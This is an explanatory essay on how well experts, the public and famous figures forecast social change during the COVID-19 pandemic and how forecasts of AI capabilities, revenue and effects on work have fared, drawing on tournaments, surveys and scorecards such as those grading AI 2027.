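Grossmann and others tested experts' forecasts in two tournaments run by the Forecasting Collaborative, which reported the results in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first, 86 teams of social, behavioral and data scientists made monthly forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose among 12 measures of American life, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, polarization, and racial and gender bias. Each team received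 monthly data going back to January 2017. In the second tournament, held in November 2020, 120 teams received newer data and forecast the remaining six months.

They scored the forecasts with a ratio:

scaled error = average miss of the forecast ÷ average month-to-month change in the earlier data

A score of 2 means that a forecast missed by twice as much as the measure usually moved from month to month before the tournament. The scientists' average was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first round and on eight in the second. That standard was hard to meet because 2020 was much more volatile than the years before it. The more useful comparison is with three baseline forecasts: the average of past values, a random walk (the latest value plus random steps like those seen in the past), and a straight line through past data.

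In the first round, the teams reliably beat all three benchmarks on only one measure, openly stated stereotypes about women and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all of them about racial or gender bias. Even when the organizers kept only the five best entries on each measure, the straight-line forecast had the smaller error about half the time.

A group of 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the historical data. The scientists were more accurate than this group on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarization, and no different on the other eight.

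Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than the public's. About four in ten forecasts in the first round came from theory or intuition alone, and these were no better than the public's. Simple statistical models beat complicated ones, and adding the expected course of the pandemic to a model didn't help. Teams did better if they mixed disciplines, or if a member had published research on the exact subject or entered a forecasting tournament before, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

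Most of these advantages were small. Having published on the subject, tournament experience and using a simple model each explained about 1 percent or less of the differences in accuracy, while using past data explained 8 to 10 percent. Luck must have mattered too, since only one of the first round's top teams was also among the second round's winners.

Many teams made the opposite mistake from Tobi Lütke and Gates. They began their forecasts near the last values they had, from January to March 2020, and so missed the first shock. Their average error fell from 3.16 in the first six months to 2.59 in the next six, although forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they look. The forecasts improved without anyone revising them because many of the measures had begun to drift back toward their old levels.

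In *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023), three of the researchers summarized both projects for general readers. They wrote that a policymaker who turned to social scientists for an accurate prediction of how people would react would be following "bad advice." They added that expertise in a specific subject helped, as when an expert in depression predicts trends in depression. Only the survey included a question about depression, and self-described expertise made no difference there. In the tournament, having published research on a subject, which is a stricter test of expertise than a scientist's own opinion, helped slightly.

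### Experts on the size of the pandemic

Experts did clearly better than laypeople in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021). In April 2020 the Cambridge researchers asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public to predict four numbers describing the pandemic at the end of the year. The experts, whom the researchers found through social media, were statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians, epidemiologists and one virologist.

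| By December 31, 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |

The experts were closer on every question, and they were still more accurate when the researchers compared them only with the quarter of the public that scored highest on a numeracy test. But they guessed less than half the actual number of deaths. Deaths are the only outcome counted directly, since the other three rest on estimates of the fatality rate that a team at Imperial College London made that October.

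The experts were also overconfident. For each question, the researchers asked everyone for a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and the public's 0.5. Because people gave their best guess first, they may have kept their ranges too close to it, which would make them look somewhat more overconfident than they were.

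The 18 American experts who guessed far too few cases for late March 2020 gave a combined 80 percent range of 10,500 to 81,500, and the real number was well above it. Their range for U.S. deaths by the end of the year was 195,000 to 1.2 million, and the official count, 379,705, fell well within it. They did better on the longer-term question because they were less certain about it and gave a wider range.

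Practiced amateurs are harder for experts to beat than the general public. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, outperformed disease modelers on several COVID-19 questions. But in early May 2020, the experts' median forecast for U.S. deaths that year was 256,000, closer to the actual toll than the Metaculus forecast of 197,000.

In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* (Davies and Ferris, 2022), public health trainees in the English East Midlands assigned probabilities to COVID-19 events. Most beat the benchmark, but only 17 people took part in the first tournament and nine in the second.

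### Why the findings differ

The best explanation is that the British experts had information the public lacked. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many had seen early estimates of the share of infected people who die. Their figures support this. The experts' lead over the most numerate quarter of the public was largest on the worldwide fatality rate, where the typical expert was off by a factor of two and the typical numerate person by nearly six. The number of deaths depended on what governments and households would do over the next eight months, and on that question the factors were 2.5 and 3.3, a gap small enough to be chance.

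In April 2020, nobody had good data on how a lockdown affects loneliness across a whole country. Psychologists know more about how individuals and small groups behave, and that knowledge may not carry over to national trends.

Behavioral researchers do have an advantage on questions closer to their daily work. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, researchers predicted the results of a behavioral study much more accurately than participants recruited at a university, with a median squared error of 0.09 compared with 0.28. But predicting the results of an experiment is a different task from predicting how a society will behave.

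In the tournament, the public also received the same historical data as the scientists, which removed one of the main advantages of being an expert. The British public got no such data. The scoring method matters less, because Hutcherson and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they scored the size of the changes instead of the direction.

This also fits the economists who forecast home working, because their survey told them about employers' plans that the public couldn't look up.

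### Interviews with eminent scholars

According to the University of Waterloo's *World after Covid*, Grossmann interviewed 57 scientists for the project, including 11 fellows of national academies and 20 presidents of major scientific societies. If standing determined accuracy, their forecasts should have been the best of the year.

In *Expert Predictions of Societal Change*, Grossmann, Twardus and colleagues (2021) analyzed the interviews and found that the scholars agreed on only a few broad themes, such as a greater appreciation of social connection and more political conflict. Their answers varied so much that a journalist could have found an eminent scholar to support almost any story about the future.

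About half of the scholars saw both good and bad in the same change, and the interview may have encouraged this. Grossmann asked every scholar which part of social life would show the most significant positive change and which the most significant negative one (Progress-Focused, *World After Covid website*, 2020). Many of the scholars also said they were uncertain, which was wise given how the surveys turned out.

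### Tetlock on fame

The suspicion that famous forecasters are worse than obscure ones comes largely from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began tracking experts' political forecasts in the late 1980s. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* describes 82,361 predictions by 284 people, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts by 284 people. The two figures probably describe the same data, since a forecast on a question with three possible outcomes includes three probabilities.

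Tetlock found that forecasters' accuracy was not related to whether they had a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information, or to their political views. The more media attention forecasters got, the less accurate they were.

Recchia and colleagues describe a finding that experts who said they often advised governments or gave interviews were more overconfident, as were those whose names drew more Google searches. Tetlock thought the cause could run both ways, because confident people are more quotable and may also seek more attention. He told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, but not very good at forecasting.

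The experts in this research easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so people go too far when they cite it as proof that experts know nothing. Still, knowing the subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Those Tetlock called "foxes," who draw on many smaller ideas, did better than "hedgehogs," who apply one big idea to everything.

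His later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the U.S. intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how one group, the Good Judgment Project, used volunteers from around the world and found several ways to make their forecasts more accurate.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) cites a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein that ranked the signs of a good forecaster. Accuracy on earlier questions came first, and measures of expertise, such as knowledge tests, came last.

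*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that in forecasting tournaments, people's accuracy in one season had a correlation of about 0.7 with their accuracy in the next, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only about 0.13 with the accuracy of any single forecast. Even an excellent record is therefore weak evidence that a particular prediction will come true, and few of the people whom journalists quoted in 2020 had published a record.

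### Fame in the five areas

No study appears to have scored the predictions that celebrities and chief executives made in 2020 as a group. The closest is a hobby project by Schnurr (2025), who built an AI system to find and grade every prediction on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four well-known technology investors. Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip overall, though one improved from 40 percent right in 2020 to 68 percent in 2025. Two AI models agreed on 89 percent of the right-or-wrong grades. The project covers every subject the hosts discussed, not just the pandemic, and it has no baseline forecast to show how hard the predictions were.

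That leaves the cases in the five areas, which are too few for statistics.

| Area | Famous forecaster | Result | Specialist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home working | Gates: over 30% of office days gone | Right direction, too high for all workdays | Barrero and colleagues: 20–22% of days at home | 4–6 points too low |
| Cities | Jerry Seinfeld: New York will recover | Right | Richard Florida: the same | Right, but missed immigration |
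| Business travel | Gates: over 50% gone | Wrong | Oxford Economics: recovery by 2023–24 | Much closer, too early |
| Online shopping | Lütke, Mark Zuckerberg: a permanent leap | Wrong | McKinsey: ten years' growth in three months | Too high |
| Health and births | Anthony Fauci: a vaccine in 12–18 months | Nearly right | Kearney and Levine: 300,000–500,000 fewer births | Wrong |

The specialists did clearly better on business travel, and better by a smaller margin on home working. A comedian with no data did as well at predicting the future of cities as a professor who studies them, and both did better than James Altucher, who had many figures. Everyone overestimated online shopping. The last row compares forecasts of different things, but Fauci, one of the most famous people in the United States in 2020, made one of the better estimates. Warren Buffett can't be placed in the table because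 he expressed a doubt about air travel instead of making a forecast.

Fame alone did not predict error in these cases. Fauci was famous, but he had also spent decades working on infectious diseases. Knowing the subject didn't guarantee accuracy either. Lütke knew as much about online shopping as almost anyone, and his company's sales were soaring, but lockdowns had distorted those sales.

Nicholas Bloom's forecasts come closest to an experiment, because his standing was much the same when he made his gloomy forecast in March 2020 as when he made an accurate one, based on a survey, later that year. The comparison is imperfect because the first forecast was about productivity and the second was about the amount of home working.

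## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

Predictions that artificial intelligence will suddenly change work and society resemble those of 2020, and the dates set for some of them have already passed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Some of the best-known predictions about jobs and companies were too bold, although customers' spending on AI has grown faster than almost anyone expected.

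### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, 169 people began a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on the kind of question Philip Tetlock studied. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but hardly changed each other's minds.

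By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four results in AI surprised both groups.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
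| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been 1 in 500 by the specialists' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But any general speed-up in AI would have brought all four closer, so the gap between the two groups was smaller than that. The 2.3 percent forecast for the olympiad was plainly too low, even though a good forecaster spreads probability over several possible scores and nobody would have put the exact outcomes near 100 percent.

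Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The specialists' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000 tons. One possible reason for the difference is that a laboratory can raise a test score by releasing one new model, while cheap hydrogen requires many companies to build plants.

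Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than two of the baseline forecasts, "no change" and "the old trend continues." The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit those baselines. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend baseline.

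### Tests that fell early

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One early question, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In August and September 2025, the experts put the chance at 20 percent by 2030 (Aigazine, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*) and 60 percent by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

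AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this with earlier forecasts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, had given a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

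Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). The question requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it could resolve years after the mathematics is done.

Forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with known answers, were also too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The leading models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup in November. Unless someone recorded a forecast in March, though,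 this rise doesn't show that anyone's prediction was wrong.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a forecast that was nearly out of date before the survey closed. Panelists predicted the longest software task an AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model's result was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8 METR, the research group that runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

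In the same survey, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The survey defined this as an AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. That forecast can't be scored for a long time, and being wrong about this year's tests doesn't prove the experts wrong about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the long-term risks.

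AI has also caught up with professional forecasters in a series of contests on Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question. In summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, effectively a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

### Why forecasters were too low

Todd blames his low forecasts partly on which trend he chose to project. AI had improved faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last or return to the earlier one. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two. After the shock of 2020, a halfway forecast was never the worst guess, and for home working it was the best. For AI it was too low, because the faster pace continued.

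He also underestimated how quickly steady percentage growth leads to large jumps. A score that doubles each period goes from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and 32. Someone who sees the first step and adds two points each time will predict 10 percent instead of 32. Such growth has to slow before it reaches 100 percent, and the online share of shopping slowed long before that, so a forecaster also has to guess when the slowdown will come.

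People who followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts that 421 people made in a survey about the end of 2025. Most came to the survey through X and an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030.

| End of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
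| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

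These forecasters were close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Using the scores at the time of the survey as their starting point is a little unfair to them, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while many were answering. o3 scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and 72 percent on SWE-bench. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the good results.

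Todd thinks the heads of AI companies came closest on capabilities. He judges that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. They may have an advantage like the one employers had in predicting home working in 2020, because they can see models that the public can't and they decide what their companies build next. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, since critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype. The executives' record looks worse on how AI will affect other people's work.

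### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed.

The grade is clearly right about jobs. Hospitals still hire and train radiologists a decade later, and an American doctor who ignored Hinton and began the usual five years of training in 2016 could start work in 2021. Hinton based his forecast about the job on a more accurate one about a single task, reading scans. AI programs have learned to spot some diseases on scans about as well as specialists, but a radiologist also discusses cases with other doctors, performs some procedures and is responsible for the diagnosis.

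Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The ledger lists the 90 percent forecast as missed too. The nearest figure from a large employer is much lower. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites an April 2025 CNBC report in which Satya Nadella put the AI-written share of Microsoft's code at up to 30 percent.

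But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's programmers, he was far off in September 2025. That October he said the forecast was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It seems fair to call the forecast right about the direction and right for the places he knew best, but far too early for everyone else. Bill Gates made a similar mistake in 2020, when he used his own canceled trips to predict other companies' travel.

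The ledger also marks Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. That is harsh, because Altman, of OpenAI, wrote only that this "may" happen. Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed too, so capability forecasts can also be too bold. Only one of the ledger's five settled forecasts came true, the olympiad gold medal. But five is a small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so these results are weak evidence about forecasts in general.

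### From code to software

Amodei's forecast raises the question of how much a programmer gains when AI writes most of the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the public record of each developer's work with data on when that developer first used an AI tool.

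They distinguished three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as the developer types. What they call a sync agent writes and edits code while the developer watches. An async agent works alone on a task until it is finished.

People who adopt a new tool may differ from those who don't, or may adopt it just as they start a busy project. The economists therefore matched each adopter with another developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when far fewer people used AI. Both developers had to be about equally active over the previous 12 weeks, and the match had to be active on the day of adoption. The two groups' work followed the same trend before adoption. To check that the method itself wasn't producing the gains, the economists also ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

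Developers who had adopted all three generations made 180 percent more commits, the sets of changes that programmers save as they work. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that others can install. A forecast that releases would grow as much as commits would have overestimated their growth sixfold.

| Average change after adopting all three kinds of tool | Multiple of earlier level |
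|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The first row also makes Amodei's forecast look more accurate. If these developers typed as much by hand as before, AI wrote 16.3 of every 17.3 lines, or 94 percent. His 90 percent was probably true of heavy AI users by 2026. That doesn't mean AI had taken over 90 percent of their work, because most of those lines were in addition to the amount they had written before.

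Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and prepare the release. In their model, the output of each stage depends on what arrives from the stage before, A, and on human effort, H. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, their estimates imply

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1 and A doubles from 1 to 2, output rises only to 1.21. If A becomes ten times as large, output reaches 1.26, and more code cannot raise it further. The same loss occurs at the next stage unless AI helps there too.

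The economists then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hadn't grown in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people take time to find the good ones, and the economists can't tell which from these data.

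The study leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit, and it measures quality only through ratings and downloads. Its estimates are averages across tools from 2022 to 2026, and newer agents already do some of the reviewing. An earlier trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19 percent, but it tested tools from early 2025. A bottleneck that delays an effect can later ease, so the 30 percent figure is a poor basis for forecasting 2030.

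### Revenue and use

Revenue is an exception to the pattern of forecasters underestimating AI's abilities and overestimating its effects. The 421 forecasters in the Epoch survey were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone, yet they predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling from a corrected starting point of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

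LEAP's superforecasters also guessed too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent.

Buying an AI service takes a few minutes, while changing how a hospital or a software team works can take years. Forecasts of sales and use therefore fared more like forecasts of test scores. Todd and most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now.

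### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed AI forecast that can already be partly checked. Published in April 2025, it is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, with numbers attached to much of it, and it ends with machines far more capable than humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

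Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the first part of the AI 2027 scenario ten months after it was published, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65, which they later raised to about 0.75 as more data came in.

The accuracy of the scenario's individual predictions varied a lot. It predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72, but the best score was 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted annualized revenue of $38 billion for the leading company, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. The scenario also correctly predicted that agents in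 2025 would be impressive, unreliable and slow to become widely used, which was a better forecast than Altman's.

The two forecasters gave their own scenario a mean grade of 0.65. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging all 15 separately would have given 0.75. They also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. On METR's measure of task length, progress was at 0.66 of the pace in the faulty graph and 1.04 of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

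The grade implies a later timeline. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to far exceeding humans during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 of the scenario's speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, it would happen from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and in February they estimated that the period would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

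This arithmetic assumes that AI is following the scenario's path at a different speed. The graded predictions cover 2025, and much of what they described was already visible as a trend. The scenario's period of rapid progress, when AI speeds up its own development, hasn't been tested, and the 2025 predictions could all be right even if it never happens.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to judge.

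The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their expected dates later during 2025. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had advanced faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

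## Judging a claim that AI will change society suddenly

In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He wrote that the entire world then changed in about three weeks. With AI, he thought in February 2026, people were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid." Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, put the number of times the essay was read at more than 70 million.

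### What Shumer claimed

The phrase "bigger than Covid" in Shumer's essay gives no quantity or date, so nobody can score it. Other parts are more specific. Shumer wrote that AI capable of "massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026, though its effects would take longer to spread through the economy. He also wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, readers can be almost certain it will do the task nearly perfectly in six months. Something like this happened on the FrontierMath test in 2026, but his claim covers every task, and a few good test results can't confirm that.

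Shumer wrote that people in technology were "not making predictions," only describing what had already happened to their own jobs. He says he tells an AI what app he wants, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product. That may be accurate, but he is making a prediction when he says he expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years. In 2020, Bill Gates also generalized from his own canceled trips to everyone else's.

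Critics mostly accepted his description of the tools and rejected his conclusions. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI completes long, complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón objected that nearly all the evidence was personal, and that the comparison with Covid fails because the virus was "indifferent to human institutions," while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement, liability rules and organizational inertia.

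### February and summer 2020

February 2020 suits Shumer's argument because most people were then underestimating what was coming. In mid-March, even virologists and epidemiologists forecast far too few American cases for the end of the month. By the summer, overestimating had become the common mistake. In June, Kearney and Levine forecast up to half a million fewer births, and in November Gates expected half of business travel to disappear. Someone who had learned from February to believe dramatic forecasts would have believed both.

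In February 2020 people misjudged how fast a virus multiplies, and later in the year they misjudged how everyone would live once it receded. Forecasts about AI have so far been wrong in a similar way. Most were too low on test scores, and several predicted too much change in jobs. Shumer could therefore be right that people underestimate the technology and wrong about what it will do to lawyers by 2031.

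It also isn't evidence for a warning that most people dismiss it. Suppose that one in 20 warnings of an enormous change comes true, and that people at first dismiss 90 percent of the true ones and 95 percent of the false ones (all three numbers are invented). The chance that a dismissed warning is true is then

0.05 × 0.90 ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 4.7 percent

which is almost the same as the 5 percent at the start. In February 2020 the useful evidence was the growth in cases abroad. The equivalent for AI is the measured growth in what the systems can do, which is a much better argument than the feeling of being early.

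### Where the comparison fails

The pandemic was a temporary shock that forced people to behave differently for a year or two, and business trips and most doctor's visits then largely returned to the old pattern. AI capability, by contrast, accumulates. A model that writes good code this year will still write it next year, and its successor will probably write it better. Prices could rise, governments could restrict access and progress could stall, but none of that would return AI to its 2022 capabilities. Predicting that the old trend would resume worked for several things in 2020, but it is a bad way to forecast what AI can do.

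The lasting share can't be applied to AI either, because AI use has not yet peaked. A better measure is how far something has moved from where it would otherwise be.

Another difference is that lockdowns forced firms to try home working in the same month, while firms take up AI one at a time and mostly by choice. This should make the change slower but harder to reverse, because people tended to keep the 2020 changes they had wanted and drop the ones that lockdown had forced on them.

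Pavón is only half right about institutions. The virus didn't need them to spread, but the social changes people predicted in 2020 depended on them. Employers decided how many days staff could work at home, and Medicare's payment rules determined whether doctors could afford to see patients by video. Those institutions changed their rules within weeks when they had to. Shumer concedes that licensing, regulation and institutional inertia will "buy time" in some industries. He and Pavón disagree about how much time, and neither gives a number.

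French data suggest that organizations are now changing more slowly than the technology. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the French central bank, the Banque de France, report a survey of some 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees, conducted between February and April 2026. Two-thirds of the firms used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Only 31 percent of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had seen productivity gains, and 38 percent of firms named a lack of uses for it as the main obstacle to using it more.

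The firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In 2020 employers' plans were among the best available forecasts of home working, so this expectation deserves some weight, though less than the 2020 plans did. Managers in 2020 had already seen how home working operated, and it was not going to change fundamentally the following year, whereas the French managers were planning around tools that will soon be out of date.

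### Normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have major effects. They argue that people should think of AI as a tool, not as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

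Their prediction relies on research into how inventions spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with it, such as an AI code editor. Early adoption follows, then a longer period in which people adapt what they do to the product. He adds that testing a model does not show whether the products are useful. The French survey fits this account well because adoption was far ahead of results. The history of home working also fits, since it was possible for years before firms reorganized around it.

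It is harder to say what would prove the two authors wrong. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that their worldview can look almost true by definition to people who share it, and say the same of the rival view. They also found it strange that some readers adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. They are right that one weak model is little evidence for their view, but by the same logic one very strong model is little evidence against it, so the prediction needs some other test.

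In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens says that people who see AI as a normal technology are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but objects to their reasoning. In the version on the forum LessWrong, the writer argues that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

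Simple arithmetic supports this objection. New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. If 2 percent of people use something and that ratio doubles every year, the share goes

2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 percent

The product still looks marginal at 7 percent after three years, then gains 58 points in the next four. Ordinary and revolutionary technologies can both start this way, so small early effects are weak evidence about later ones. They aren't evidence of a coming surge either, since many products stop at 7 percent.

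The serious argument for a sudden break has three parts. First, AI might replace workers in many kinds of jobs. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans," according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. When factories automated, workers could retrain for office jobs, but if AI gets better at most office work at once, there may be nowhere similar to go. Second, AI might remove the bottlenecks that now slow it down, for example by reviewing code as well as writing it. Third, AI might speed up research on AI itself. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, expects nothing like this soon, but he concedes that standard economic models allow for something resembling a "singularity," or runaway growth, if AI automates innovation.

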